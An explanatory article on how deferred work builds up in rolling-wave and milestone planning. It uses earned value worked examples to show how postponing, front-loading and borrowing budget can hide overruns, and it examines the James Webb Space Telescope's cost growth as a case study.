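# Bow waves of deferred work in rolling-wave and milestone planning

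## What a bow wave is and how plans leave room for one

In public budgeting and project management, a bow wave is an accumulation of work or funding need that planners have postponed beyond the period they are planning or reporting in detail. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, defined a funding bow wave as a large, impending rise in the need for money. According to GAO, this occurs when agencies defer programme costs beyond their programming periods, the years for which they prepare detailed budgets, and it often happens when an agency takes on more programmes than its resources can support.

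The agency in that case maintains the US stock of nuclear warheads. Only its estimates for the next five years had to fit within the President's budget, so it could move costs past year five without breaking any limit. In 2017 GAO found that the agency's deferred work was contributing to a sharp rise in later funding needs. The agency's parent, the Department of Energy, requested 25 percent more for weapons modernisation in its fiscal year 2021 budget, which GAO took as a sign that the bow wave had arrived. A 2018 policy review had also accelerated one programme, so deferral may not explain the whole increase.

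Todd Harrison, then a defence budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used the phrase a little differently. In *Defense Modernization Plans Through the 2020s* (Harrison, 2016), he applied it to long-term modernisation plans that rely on a large increase in future funding. He wrote that such plans typically appear when the overall defence budget falls and planners delay programmes or stretch them out. He compared the effect to a ship using up energy as it pushes a big wave in front of its hull, because a big wave of unfunded purchases drags on defence by making programmes unstable and buying inefficient.

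GAO's definition requires that somebody moved a cost. Harrison's requires only that the plan needs much more money later, which can happen because many programmes reach their most expensive years together. Both definitions are mainly about money, but work piles up in the same way, and the usual method of planning large projects leaves room for it.

### How rolling-wave planning works

Rolling-wave planning means planning near-term work in detail and later work coarsely, then adding detail to the later work as it approaches. Suppose a small team has twelve months and $1.08 million to build a weather buoy. The hull and mooring are ordinary engineering, but the buoy must also carry a new salinity sensor that will run unattended for a year, and nobody on the team has built one.

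The team starts by listing all the work and giving each piece dates and a budget. Once the client approves this plan, it becomes the baseline against which the team will measure its progress.

| Work | When | Budget | Form in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull design | Weeks 1–4 | $50,000 | Work package |
| Hull construction | Weeks 5–9 | $100,000 | Work package |
| Mooring | Weeks 5–9 | $60,000 | Work package |
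| Float test | Weeks 10–13 | $40,000 | Work package |
| Power and electronics | Months 4–6 | $250,000 | Planning package |
| Salinity sensor | Months 7–10 | $350,000 | Planning package |
| Sea trial | Months 11–12 | $150,000 | Planning package |
| **Baseline** | **12 months** | **$1,000,000** | |

A work package is a near-term piece of work with its own scope, dates, budget and measure of progress. GAO's *EVM Process* gives a typical length of four to six weeks. The float test, for example, has two trials, and the team agrees beforehand that passing each one is worth half of the $40,000.

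A planning package is a coarse block of later work that has a budget and rough dates but no detailed tasks yet. According to GAO's *Rolling Wave Planning*, one package can cover several months of effort or a whole future contract. In the buoy plan, the entire entry for one package is "salinity sensor, four months, $350,000."

The Department of Defense's *DoD EVMSIG* (2019), the guide US defence officials use to judge contractors' progress-measurement systems, requires every planning package to have a scope and a budget, and bars contractors from spending that budget on other work. Contractors must also convert the package into work packages before anyone starts the work. So towards the end of month 3 the buoy team breaks up the $250,000 for power and electronics into, say, a battery package, a solar charging package and a data radio package, each with dates and a way to tell when it is finished.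 It does the same for the sensor before month 7. The guide also calls for a "freeze period", a near-term period in which the team needs special approval to change the plan.

GAO usually recommends planning work in detail six months to a year ahead, though some projects detail only two or three months. It considers work hard to forecast clearly beyond nine to twelve months. It prefers to end each wave at a milestone rather than an arbitrary date. A milestone is a dated event, such as a design review or test, by which stated results are due. The buoy's first wave runs to the end of the float test, and the sensor has its own milestone, an acceptance test at the end of month 10.

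The team also keeps a reserve, money or time held back for problems that have not yet appeared. Here it is $80,000, about 7 percent of the total; GAO cites research in which programmes typically set aside 5 to 10 percent. The reserve is outside the baseline and is not assigned to any task. If the mooring chain turns out to need a heavier anchor, the manager can move money from the reserve into the mooring budget, but she is not allowed to use it to erase an overrun that has already happened.

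When a planning package's start date approaches, a team can either divide it into work packages or postpone it. Pasko (2006), in *Using planning packages to achieve earned-value goals*, tells project managers to review these packages routinely and do one or the other. His own team, a subcontractor on one project, had planned integration and testing as a single planning package starting in January 2006. When an earlier milestone slipped, the team left the package undetailed and "moved to the right", meaning later on the schedule. The team later planned the work in detail as two work packages. Waiting seems reasonable in this case, since nobody can integrate parts that do not exist yet, but a team can also postpone a package for worse reasons.

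### Measuring progress with earned value

By the end of month 3, the buoy team has spent $240,000 of a planned $250,000, so judged by spending alone it is $10,000 under budget. But it has passed only one of the two float trials, so the plan budgeted $230,000 for the work it has finished. GAO's *What EVM Is* gives a more extreme example, a $4 million railway contract for four miles of track. After three of the four weeks, the builder has spent $2 million but has laid only one mile.

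Earned value management, the EVM of these titles, corrects for this by tracking three amounts:

- **Planned value (PV)** is the budgeted worth of the work that the team should have done by now: $250,000.
- **Earned value (EV)** is the budgeted worth of the work actually completed so far: $230,000.
- **Actual cost (AC)** is what that completed work has cost: $240,000.

Many US government documents call planned value "budgeted cost for work scheduled" and earned value "budgeted cost for work performed". GAO's *Contract Performance Reports* gives both sets of names. The budget at completion (BAC) is the whole baseline, $1 million for the buoy. Managers track indices calculated from these amounts.

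| Measure | Formula | Buoy, end of month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV ÷ AC | 230 ÷ 240 = 0.96 |
| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV ÷ PV | 230 ÷ 250 = 0.92 |
| Estimate at completion (EAC) | BAC ÷ CPI | $1,000,000 ÷ 0.958 = about $1.04 million |

A CPI below 1 means the work cost more than budgeted, and an SPI below 1 means the team did less than planned. The EAC forecasts what the whole project will have cost when it is finished. The version in the table is the general formula on the Department of Energy's *DOE EVMS Gold Card* (2008), a one-page crib of earned value formulas. Another way to write it shows what it assumes:

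EAC = AC + (BAC − EV) ÷ CPI

That is the money already spent, plus the budget for the remaining work divided by the team's cost efficiency so far. The two versions agree because EV ÷ CPI equals AC. GAO's *Project Future Performance* recommends calculating several EACs with different efficiency factors. Dividing the remaining work by CPI tends to give a best case. Dividing it by CPI × SPI, on the theory that catching up costs extra, gives what many analysts treat as a worst case. For the buoy, that is about $1.11 million.

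### Unfunded work, low-priority work and hard work

The sensor and the sea trial both appear late in the buoy plan, each as a line with a budget, but they could be there for different reasons.

Some work is postponed for lack of money. Suppose the client can pay only $850,000 of the baseline this year, so the team moves the $150,000 sea trial to next year. The team knows how to run a sea trial, and its estimate is as good as before, apart from inflation, but next year's budget has to be $150,000 bigger. GAO and Harrison describe the same kind of bow wave on a far larger scale.

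Other work is low-priority. The sea trial package includes a printed manual for harbour staff, and nothing else in the project depends on it. If the team leaves it until last and the money runs out, the client still gets a working buoy, with a phone number to call instead of a manual. Similarly, the options GAO suggested to the nuclear agency in 2017 included delaying the start of particular programmes, or cancelling them, if budgets fell short, which would require someone to decide which programmes mattered least.

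Teams also postpone hard work, whose method, cost or even feasibility is uncertain. The team has the money for the sensor, and the buoy is useless without it, but the team schedules the sensor for month 7 because it already knows how to build a hull and can start on that right away. Postponing hard work can mean redoing finished work. If the sensor draws twice the expected power, the team will have to rework the electronics package and perhaps the hull, after paying for both.

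A single work package can be unfunded, low-priority and hard at once, and planners rarely record in the schedule why an item is where it is. Writing on bow waves is mostly about unfunded work and, to a lesser degree, low-priority work. The claim that planners put work off because it is hard needs its own evidence, so the later sections treat the three separately.

### Why coarse packages make sense, and what they can hide

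Leaving the sensor as one block is reasonable while the team knows little about the work. If the team wrote out forty sensor tasks in month 1, every date would be a guess, and it would probably rewrite most of the tasks before month 7. GAO warns that more detail does not necessarily mean more accuracy, and that detailing ill-defined work too early forces constant revision and can make the schedule worse. Pasko argues that planning packages let a manager budget for an effort without pretending to define a task that no one understands yet. Under the industry standard for earned value, whose guidelines appear on the Department of Defense's *Policy and Guidance* page, contractors are to hold far-term effort in larger planning packages where they cannot divide it into work packages. A coarse block is also far better than leaving the sensor out, because the client sees a total cost from the start.

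The $350,000 is a guess too, and the team's measurements will not test it for six months. The Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions* does not allow a contractor to claim any performance against a planning package, so the CPI of 0.96 comes entirely from hulls and moorings. If the sensor really costs $700,000 and everything else continues at its present efficiency, the buoy will cost about $1.38 million. Yet the EAC in month 3 is still $1.04 million, and even the pessimistic version is only $1.11 million, because neither formula contains any information about sensors beyond the original guess.

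Research cited by GAO suggests it would be unusual for the buoy to finish at $1.38 million. Once a programme is 20 percent complete, its cumulative CPI usually moves by less than 10 percent, and when it moves it mostly gets worse. The buoy is 23 percent complete, and its CPI would have to fall from 0.96 to about 0.73, roughly a quarter, for it to finish at that figure. But this is a pattern across many contracts, and it gives little reassurance about a particular plan whose one real unknown comes near the end.

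The guess is also more likely to be too low than too high. GAO's *Analyze Performance* reports the Defense Department's experience that all contracts are front-loaded to some degree, because people know more about near-term work than far-term work. Front-loading means giving early tasks a disproportionate share of the budget, leaving too little for later ones. GAO says front-loading tends to hide problems until it is too late to correct them.

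An EAC can come from reassessing the remaining work instead of from an index. The Defense Department expects contractors to do this every month, planning packages included, and to build up a full forecast at least once a year. Reassessing helps only if somebody has learned something about the sensor since the last forecast. Otherwise the reviewer sees the same four months and the same $350,000. For this reason GAO, which otherwise accepts coarse blocks, says planners should break a planning package into smaller activities if it carries significant risk or sits on or near the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finish date. If the buoy team did that in month 1, it would have to write down a first sensor task, probably a bench prototype, and could test the prototype while the hull was still being designed.

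## How postponed work keeps progress reports healthy

The client could learn nothing about the sensor from the buoy team's month-3 forecast because the team had not started on it. If the team had done the same tasks in a different order, with the same budgets and costs, the forecast would have been different.

A team has ten work packages, each with a budget of $10,000, so the budget at completion is $100,000. Eight packages are routine and will cost $10,000 each. The other two are hard and will cost $30,000 each, though nobody on the team knows that yet. The true total is $140,000. A package earns its full $10,000 when the team finishes it, even if it cost three times as much. This is the normal practice, as described in GAO's *Other Benefits of EVM*.

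### The same work in two orders

The table shows the project in thousands of dollars, first with the routine packages done first and then with the hard ones done first. The last two columns show the EAC calculated in two common ways.

| Order | Packages finished | Earned value | Actual cost | CPI | BAC ÷ CPI | Actual cost + remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine first | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
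| Routine first | 8 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Routine first | 9 | 90 | 110 | 0.82 | 122 | 120 |
| Routine first | 10 | 100 | 140 | 0.71 | 140 | 140 |
| Hard first | 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 300 | 120 |
| Hard first | 2 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 | 300 | 140 |
| Hard first | 5 | 50 | 90 | 0.56 | 180 | 140 |
| Hard first | 10 | 100 | 140 | 0.71 | 140 | 140 |

If the team does the routine work first, the CPI stays at exactly 1.0 through the first eight packages, and both formulas forecast a final cost of $100,000. By then the team has earned 80 percent of the budgeted value, but it has only $20,000 left and needs $60,000 to finish, even though nobody has made an accounting error. The forecast rises to about $122,000 when the ninth package ends and reaches $140,000 when the tenth ends, after the money has been spent.

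A standard check on forecasts would not catch this. GAO describes the to-complete performance index (TCPI), which is the budget for the remaining work divided by the money left under the forecast. As a rule of thumb, a forecast is too optimistic if its TCPI is more than 5 percentage points above the CPI. After eight packages the TCPI is 20 ÷ (100 − 80) = 1.0, the same as the CPI, so the $100,000 forecast passes.

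The SPI depends on how the team staffs the hard packages. Suppose the plan allows one month per package and the team costs $10,000 a month, so each hard package takes three months. With routine work first, the SPI is 1.0 for eight months, falls to 0.80 in month 10, and is back at 1.0 when the project ends in month 14, four months late. The SPI always ends at 1.0 because the team has by then done all the planned work. GAO points out that a cost overrun, by contrast, is very unlikely to correct itself. If the team instead hired enough people to finish each hard package in its planned month, the SPI would stay at 1.0 throughout.

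If the same small team does the hard work first, the SPI is 0.33 in month 6. The client learns that the project is in trouble on both time and cost while it still has eight months to run.

### Why both forecast formulas can be wrong

The hard-first reports give early warning, but their headline forecast is badly wrong. After two hard packages, BAC ÷ CPI gives $300,000, more than double the true total. The team has spent $60,000, and the formula applies the same efficiency to the remaining $80,000 of budgeted work, which adds about $240,000 ($80,000 ÷ 0.33). But the eight remaining packages are routine and will cost $80,000.

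Adding the remaining budget to the actual cost gives $60,000 + $80,000 = $140,000, which is the correct total. This formula is accurate when the overrun so far is a one-off and every remaining budget is right, as is the case once the hard packages are finished. One package earlier, it gave only $120,000 because the second hard package was still budgeted at $10,000. In the routine-first order, it gives $100,000 after eight packages, as BAC ÷ CPI does.

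To choose between the formulas, the analyst has to know what kind of work is left, because the totals alone aren't enough. If all ten packages were hard, the figures after two of them would be the same, with $20,000 earned and $60,000 spent, but the true total would be $300,000. *Assessing the Impact of Front Loading on the CPI and EAC*, an article by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates, makes the same point with a project that finishes engineering development at a CPI of 0.87, and questions whether its operations and testing would run at that efficiency too.

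Research has found that a project's CPI rarely changes much after the first fifth of the project. Humphreys & Associates suggests that the CPI's record as a predictor may be partly self-fulfilling, because contractors and buyers who were unsure what an under-budgeted project would really cost settled on the CPI as an apparently objective measure. The article has no data to support this, so it is only a reason to treat the finding with caution.

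### The rules, and hard work that keeps moving later

Contractors on major US government acquisitions must follow an earned value standard called EIA-748. The current revision, SAE International's *Earned Value Management Systems* (2026), has 27 guidelines, down from 32. Ugljesa, Olsen and Rodewald (2025) presented the 27 in draft in *EIA748 Rev E*. The Defense Department interprets the older 32 in DoD (2019), its guide for judging contractors, and issued a new edition in June 2026. While the new guidelines were still in draft, Humphreys & Associates judged in *Planning Ahead for the EIA-748 Standard for EVMS Revision E* (2025) that the requirements were generally the same.

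Contractors often fall short of these rules. The Department of Energy (2022) reported that, in only five compliance reviews since 2019, it found contractors consistently failing 16 of the 32 guidelines on average. They most often failed the guideline on scheduling work in sequence.

Several practices, some within the rules and some not, can make a project look better in progress reports than it is. None of them requires an intent to deceive.

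A planner can put the hard packages last in the first plan, as in the routine-first order. CPI, SPI and both calculated forecasts then look perfect for the first eight packages. The rules allow this because contractors must show the sequence of tasks and their dependencies but don't have to schedule uncertain work early. In the draft that Ugljesa and colleagues presented, only the guideline on the whole-programme forecast mentions risk. A manager who suspected that the hard packages would cost triple should therefore forecast $140,000 from the start, whatever the CPI, while one who suspected nothing would forecast $100,000 in good faith.

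A team can also start with a sensible order and drift away from it. Suppose the plan puts the hard packages in months 3 and 4, but the team does two routine packages then instead. It has still earned the planned $40,000, so the SPI is 1.0 without any change to the baseline. The SPI depends only on the budgeted value of the finished work, so all packages worth $10,000 count equally. Sparrow (2002), in *Integrating scheduling and earned value management (EVM) metrics*, calls the schedule variance (earned value minus planned value) more of an "accomplishment variance" for this reason, and tells managers to check individual tasks for late ones that set the finish date.

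In that case the schedule would still list two overdue packages. If the team moved them to months 9 and 10 when it next replanned, they would no longer be overdue.

Replanning can also restore the SPI directly. Suppose the team does no work in month 3 because its only specialist is ill. It has earned $20,000 of a planned $30,000, an SPI of 0.67. If it moves the month-3 package to a later month, planned value falls to $20,000 and the SPI returns to 1.0. The CPI doesn't change, because the team has spent nothing on the package. According to Humphreys & Associates' *What is a Rubber Baseline?*, practitioners in the 1970s called this "snowplowing", one kind of rubber baseline, which is a plan that managers keep adjusting so that variances never show.

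Whether the rules allow a team to postpone work depends on the reason. DoD accepts that teams have to replan when technical problems make the old approach unrealistic. It expects them to document the change and mostly leave the freeze period alone, and it says they should not use replanning to "mask legitimate variances". The schedule entry can look the same whether a team had a real technical reason or wanted to avoid a bad month. Routine rolling-wave updates are not a rubber baseline, according to Humphreys & Associates, and many contractors make them without a formal change request. DoD still expects contractors to be able to reconcile the new scope, dates and resources with the old ones.

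Postponing work without moving the finish date also leaves less time to do it. If the buoy's sensor work slips from month 7 to month 9 and the sea trial stays in month 11, the team has to fit four months of work into two. NDIA's *Planning & Scheduling Excellence Guide* (2022), from a US defence industry association, advises planners to avoid shortening planning packages to hold end dates. Shortening them would not change the CPI or the SPI, because planning packages earn no value.

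A team can reset the record openly with an over-target baseline, a budget larger than the contract's that the customer must approve. In the hard-first project, after two packages, the team could set planned value, earned value and actual cost all to $60,000 and keep $80,000 for the remaining work. The CPI becomes 1.0 and the new total, $140,000, is correct. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* explains that if old variances get too big, managers may miss newer problems that they could still fix. But if the team reset after only one hard package, it would set all three values to $30,000 and keep $90,000 for the remaining work. It would then report a CPI of 1.0 against a total of $120,000, with the second hard package still budgeted at $10,000. DoD wants contractors to set variances to zero sparingly.

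### Front-loaded budgets

So far every package has had the same budget. If early packages get generous budgets and later packages get tight ones, the CPI can rise above 1 on a project that is heading for an overrun.

Humphreys & Associates gives an example of two activities that will each actually cost 50, for which the manager has budgeted only 90 in total. If she splits the budget evenly, the first activity finishes with a CPI of 0.9, and BAC ÷ CPI gives the correct total of 100. If she splits it 60 and 30, the first activity finishes with a CPI of 1.2 and the forecast is 75. Spending passes that forecast halfway through the second activity, when there is little time left to respond.

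Front-loading does less damage when the total budget is right. If a budget of 100 is split 60 and 40, the halfway forecast of about 83 is too low, but the project still finishes on budget unless the funder sees the apparent saving and takes the money away.

In the ten-package project, suppose the planner keeps the total budget at $100,000 but gives the eight routine packages $11,250 each and the two hard ones $5,000 each. After the routine work the team has earned $90,000 and spent $80,000, so the CPI is 1.125 and the forecast is about $89,000. The project looks 90 percent complete and on course to finish $11,000 under budget, but the two hard packages will still cost $60,000. The SPI stays at 1.0 because planned value and earned value use the same inflated budgets.

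Front-loaded budgets meet the draft standard's requirement that package budgets add up to their account's budget. DoD also asks contractors to match each account's budget to the effort its work needs, partly to prevent "inadvertent front-loading". Deliberate front-loading therefore breaks the rules, but Humphreys & Associates considers it extremely difficult to detect. Some honest plans look the same, because a project may need its most expensive engineers at the start, where it expects the most risk, or may buy most of its materials early. The draft standard lets a team claim earned value for materials as soon as they arrive, so a project that buys its steel in month 1 can report a good deal of progress before anyone has cut it.

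Honest planners also really do front-load budgets, and not only because they know more about the early work. For example, a customer may negotiate the price down without removing any work, and the contractor then takes the whole cut out of the later packages so that the team can afford to start.

Fixed-price subcontracts inflate the CPI in a related way. Suppose the ten-package project also includes a $100,000 subcontract, which a supplier has finished at that price. After two hard packages, the team's own CPI is 0.33, but the combined CPI is $120,000 ÷ $160,000 = 0.75. The rules allow managers to report the combined figure, but Humphreys & Associates considers applying the CPI to the whole contract a misuse when fixed-price work makes up a large share.

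### Borrowing from later packages

Doing the hard packages first gives an early warning only if the team leaves the other packages' budgets unchanged. Suppose the team does the two hard packages, spends $60,000, and covers the $40,000 overrun by taking the entire budgets of the last four routine packages. Each hard package then has a budget of $30,000. The team has earned $60,000 and spent $60,000, so the CPI is 1.0 instead of 0.33, and both formulas give $100,000.

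The team then does four routine packages. It has now earned $100,000 and spent $100,000. On paper the project is complete and on budget, but it has no money for the four remaining packages, which will cost $40,000.

A team would more likely take a little from every routine package. If it took $5,000 from each of the eight, the CPI would be 1.0 after the hard work and then fall gradually, to 0.83 after five packages and 0.71 at the end. A reviewer seeing that decline would probably blame the routine work, which is going as it should. The SPI stays at 1.0 in both versions as long as the team moves planned value forward along with the budget and finishes packages on time.

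Spending later work's budget on current work used to be called "surfing", according to Humphreys & Associates, and one of the better-known examples is the US Navy's A-12 aircraft programme, which the government cancelled. DoD forbids spending a later package's budget on other work. *EVM Cross Reference Checklist*, which is used to check contractors' systems, includes a question on whether planning is detailed enough to constrain the use of future budget on current work. Some contractors have lost official validation of their earned value systems because a project used later years' budget to finish near-term work.

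GAO accepts one way of moving budget between packages that looks similar to borrowing. If a team's finished work cost less than planned, its remaining packages may also have too much budget, and the manager could move some of the excess into the reserve for critical work. Borrowing instead takes money from packages because they haven't started yet, and often nobody knows what those packages will cost.

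A manager can end up borrowing from later work without intending to hide an overrun. Humphreys & Associates' *EVM Terminology* describes projects that use up their reserve early, often on things it was not meant for. When rework or a redesign is needed later, the manager has to find a "home" for the cost and may, inadvisably, take budget from unopened work packages. If the buoy team had spent its $80,000 reserve by month 5 and the solar charger then needed redesigning, the sensor's $350,000 would be the largest untouched budget in the plan.

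### Milestones passed with content removed

A team can also count unfinished work as finished. Suppose the first hard package ends with a milestone, and the team spends the package's $10,000 budget by the due date but does only a third of the work. It declares the milestone met and puts the rest on a list of open items. It has earned $10,000 and spent $10,000, so the CPI and SPI are both 1.0 and the milestone is on time. The remaining work will cost another $20,000, which is not in any package or budget.

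If the team records that cost honestly, the reports will show spending with no earned value. GAO lists this among the anomalies analysts should look for because it can mean that a team is doing unbudgeted work. If the team charges the time to whichever package is open, a later routine package will look inefficient for no obvious reason. Some managers reopen the finished package and take back the value it earned, which Humphreys & Associates also calls inadvisable.

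The rules don't allow the team to claim the full $10,000. Under the draft standard, teams measure progress with criteria they set beforehand, and DoD expects those criteria to be objective and to match the project's technical goals. But a team with loose criteria can follow them and still claim too much. If the buoy's month-10 milestone is "acceptance test held", the team earns the $350,000 even if the sensor drifts out of tolerance after two days. It wouldn't if the milestone were "sensor stays within tolerance for 30 days". Whoever wrote the loose version in month 1 may not have known what the team would need to prove about the sensor.

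Pressure to meet the next date makes it easier to accept a milestone with little completed work behind it. NDIA warns programme teams not to focus only on what drives near-term milestones and lose sight of later obligations.

A customer and a contractor can legitimately agree to take work out of a milestone, for instance when a part is late and the rest of the test is still worth doing. The budget must then move with the work, because DoD does not allow a package to have scope without budget. In the example, two-thirds of the hard package and about $6,700 of its budget would move to a new, later package. The team would still meet the milestone on time, and the SPI would still be 1.0 because the planned value moves too. But the team would have earned about $3,300 for the $10,000 it spent, a CPI of 0.33, so the client would know that the work was costing three times its budget.

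## Projects that postponed work: the Webb telescope, warships and aircraft

In the ten-package project, leaving the hard work until last kept the CPI at 1.0 until most of the money was spent. Few real projects leave a record of what work they postponed, when and why. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope has one because Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, asked in 2010 for an outside review of the telescope's rising cost.

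Webb is an infrared telescope with a 6.5-metre mirror, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A sunshield the size of a tennis court keeps it colder than liquid nitrogen. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed the project and built some of the telescope, and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman was the main contractor. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), whose members were mostly veteran managers of space projects, spent two months interviewing people and checking budgets. It found the technical work commendable and often excellent, and blamed the rising cost and the delays on budgeting and management.

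### Staying within each year's budget

Each year NASA gave the Webb project a sum based mostly on what the agency could afford. The project planned enough work to use every dollar and set little aside. When something cost more than expected, managers postponed lower-priority work to a later year and spent its money on the problem, which kept the project within its yearly allocation.

The panel had little objection to the project postponing work while the team was still inventing the technology. In July 2008, at a confirmation review, NASA approved Webb for construction and accepted a total cost of nearly $5 billion and a launch in June 2014. But the project kept postponing work after that.

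NASA already knew that the reserve was a weak point. According to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), a review team reported in 2006 that Webb's reserve was about 19 percent, when a project so complex needed 25 to 30 percent, and that the money would arrive too late. NASA added reserve at the 2008 review, but put most of it in the later years:

| Fiscal year | Approved baseline | Project's own budget | Reserve | Reserve as share of project's budget |
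|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $439 million | $376 million | $63 million | 17% |
| 2010 | $429 million | $313 million | $116 million | 37% |
| 2011 | $365 million | $191 million | $174 million | 91% |
| 2012 | $304 million | $156 million | $148 million | 95% |
| 2013 | $260 million | $135 million | $125 million | 93% |

Goddard's policy called for at least 25 percent every year. The high percentages from 2011 are shares of budgets that were far too small. The project expected its costs to drop by 16 percent in 2009 and 58 percent in 2011, although the panel noted that costs normally keep rising after the preliminary design review, which Webb had just reached. The project had not built up a full estimate from its individual tasks since it signed the main contract in 2002. It also left out every "threat", its term for a problem that might need money but had no budget yet.

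NASA's own independent cost estimators had projected about $0.5 billion more than the review board recommended. In the panel's year-by-year comparison, the estimators' figure exceeds the approved baseline by $643 million up to launch. Even for 2012, when the reserve was 95 percent of the project's budget, the estimators expected Webb to need $134 million more than the whole baseline.

Postponed work began to use up the reserve almost at once. In fiscal year 2008 the project spent nearly $70 million more than it had projected at the July review, less than three months before the year ended. NASA added money, but too late to keep $50 million to $70 million of planned work from being postponed to 2009. The project therefore started 2009 with a backlog about as large as its entire $63 million reserve for that year. NASA added more money in 2009 and early 2010, but by the time it arrived, some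 threats had become definite costs that used it up, and new threats had appeared.

The most visible work the project postponed was on the spacecraft, which provides the telescope's basic services. In late 2010 the team had done little work on the spacecraft, and its critical design review was still months away. Managers had chosen to work on the harder technologies first, such as the mirrors. The same order gave the earlier warning in the ten-package project. Garth Illingworth, the panel's astronomer, told Congress in *Statement of Garth Illingworth at House Hearing* (2011) that starting early on the mirrors had been a wise decision.

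The panel still called the spacecraft's delay another example of postponing work to fit a tight budget. It warned that the spacecraft would have to accommodate any mismatches in heat, vibration or fit with parts the team had already designed. In 2012 GAO found the spacecraft more than 200 kilograms over its mass allocation, which Northrop Grumman corrected by late 2013. But project officials had worried about the telescope's mass from the beginning, so the delay may not have caused the excess.

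Webb's bow wave was therefore mostly unfunded work, and managers chose to postpone lower-priority items. The project is good evidence that yearly budgets can push work into later years, but weak evidence that planners avoid hard problems.

### Red reports that managers explained away

Webb's cost reports, unlike those of the invented projects, showed problems. NASA rated the project "red" on cost in seven of the nine quarters after the 2008 review, and the first warnings came within weeks. Northrop Grumman's CPI was consistently about 0.8. Only the yearly budget looked healthy, because the project kept adjusting the work to fit it.

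NASA's leaders saw the red ratings but expected some trouble, because they knew that the early reserves were thin. They also blamed the overruns on Northrop Grumman's failure to control costs, a view the panel found widespread within NASA. The panel disagreed. It judged the contractor's financial performance typical for a NASA project, and found that overruns on the instruments and the module that Goddard managed itself were similar in percentage terms. NASA did not require its centres to use earned value on work they managed internally, which may have made the contractor's overrun easier to see.

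The Webb project team left known problems out of its budget because it budgeted for a threat only once the threat was certain to happen. Shortly after the confirmation review, officials at NASA headquarters complained that Northrop Grumman had submitted a large, unexpected overrun of $90 million, although the project team had asked the company for the proposal.

The project reported monthly and quarterly to several layers of management, none of which had analysts who checked the figures independently. The panel called this "over reporting and under reviewing." Officials responded to the red ratings by adding money a little at a time, in amounts based on the same flawed budget.

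Some managers also knew that work was being postponed and let this continue. NASA's Astrophysics Division funded Webb alongside its other missions, and Webb took about 40 percent of the division's 2010 budget. Paying for Webb in full might have meant cutting those missions. Division officials told the panel they had given the project everything its managers requested, while the managers said they had never had enough. Both could be right if the managers requested only what they expected to get. The panel found that the project's 2008 budget simply matched a budget request the government had prepared months earlier.

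### What the postponed work cost

The panel estimated that Webb would cost about $6.5 billion and could not launch before September 2015. It had no time for a full independent estimate, so it compared several rough methods, including one based on the cost growth of 20 earlier missions, and settled on a range of $6.2 billion to $6.8 billion.

That is about $1.5 billion more than NASA had approved two years earlier, and postponed work explains only part of the increase. If the independent estimators were right, the budget was already some $640 million short at the confirmation review, so work the project postponed later cannot have caused that part of the increase.

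The panel's best-known claim is that postponed work costs two to three times as much. It called this typical in one place, and elsewhere wrote that postponing "potentially doubles or triples costs." It attributed the increase to the effect on other tasks that depend on the postponed one. For example, a team might have to stand idle, or test its instrument against a mock-up and then again with the real part. Illingworth told Congress that the multiple was an average and was well established in the experience of people who manage large high-technology projects.

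The figure is best treated as a rule of thumb from experienced people, because neither the panel nor Illingworth showed a calculation or named a set of projects behind it. The panel put the doubling and tripling in an "assessment", which it defined as an opinion, rather than a "finding", which it offered as fact. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2014) also reports that postponing work before 2011 made that work more expensive, but it gives no multiple.

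Even if the rule is right, postponed work explains little of Webb's cost growth in 2008. The $50 million to $70 million of work postponed to 2009 would have cost $100 million to $210 million. The project postponed more work in the following years, but the panel gave no total.

The cost of finishing late is easier to measure. The panel expected each year of delay to add about $300 million, or $25 million a month, because the project would keep paying for its staff and facilities. Later figures are similar. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Tom Young, who led another review of Webb, said delays were costing about $1 million a day. The new 2018 plan added $828 million for 29 months of delay, or about $29 million a month, though some of that money paid for repairs.

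These figures show how the cost of postponed work could double. Suppose a project that spends $25 million a month postpones a $10 million job, which delays the launch by 12 days. The delay costs about $10 million, so the job has effectively doubled in price. A 24-day slip would triple it. But a 12-day slip adds only 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million job, and postponing a job that nothing else depends on may add little more than inflation. No single multiple can be right for all postponed work, and the important factor is whether postponing the work delays the finish date.

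In 2005 NASA raised Webb's estimated cost to $4.5 billion. GAO attributed about half of the increase to delays, including a one-year wait for a decision about the launch rocket and a ten-month delay caused by limits on the 2006 and 2007 budgets. This supports the view that tight yearly budgets raise the total cost, but GAO's breakdown doesn't show how much work the project postponed, so it can't be used to calculate a multiple.

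The panel said that a 2015 launch needed about $250 million extra in each of 2011 and 2012, and that without this money the total cost would probably grow by more than the amount withheld. Later events seem at first to test this claim. NASA found only a small amount extra for 2011, and provided $530 million in all for 2012 instead of the $640 million the panel wanted, a total shortfall of at most roughly $375 million. In 2011 NASA put the new total cost at $8.835 billion, $2.3 billion above the panel's estimate.

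Illingworth thought the missing money explained why the cost grew so much. But NASA had also changed how it made the estimate, building it up from individual tasks and putting adequate reserves in every year, as the panel had recommended. Illingworth called the panel's own estimate "short and superficial." The $2.3 billion therefore includes both the cost of deferring work and the correction of an estimate that was probably too low.

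### Two replans and a launch

| Date | Estimated total cost | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | $1 billion to $3.5 billion | 2007 to 2011 |
| March 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 |
| April 2009 (baseline) | $4.964 billion | June 2014 |
| October 2010 (panel) | About $6.5 billion | September 2015 at the earliest |
| 2011 (replan) | $8.835 billion | October 2018 |
| June 2018 (replan) | $9.66 billion | March 2021 |
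| December 2021 | About $9.7 billion | Launched |

In 2011, the House Appropriations Committee recommended ending the Webb telescope project, but Congress kept it and capped its development cost at $8 billion. That year's replan included 13 months of funded schedule reserve.

By September 2013 the project was again short of money for the current year. GAO found that it had already committed about 60 percent of its reserve for 2014 and 42 percent of its reserve for 2015. Officials said they might have to postpone work, but this time they could move it into the months the plan had set aside for delays, without changing the launch date. GAO warned that the project would need those months later, when it assembled and tested the telescope.

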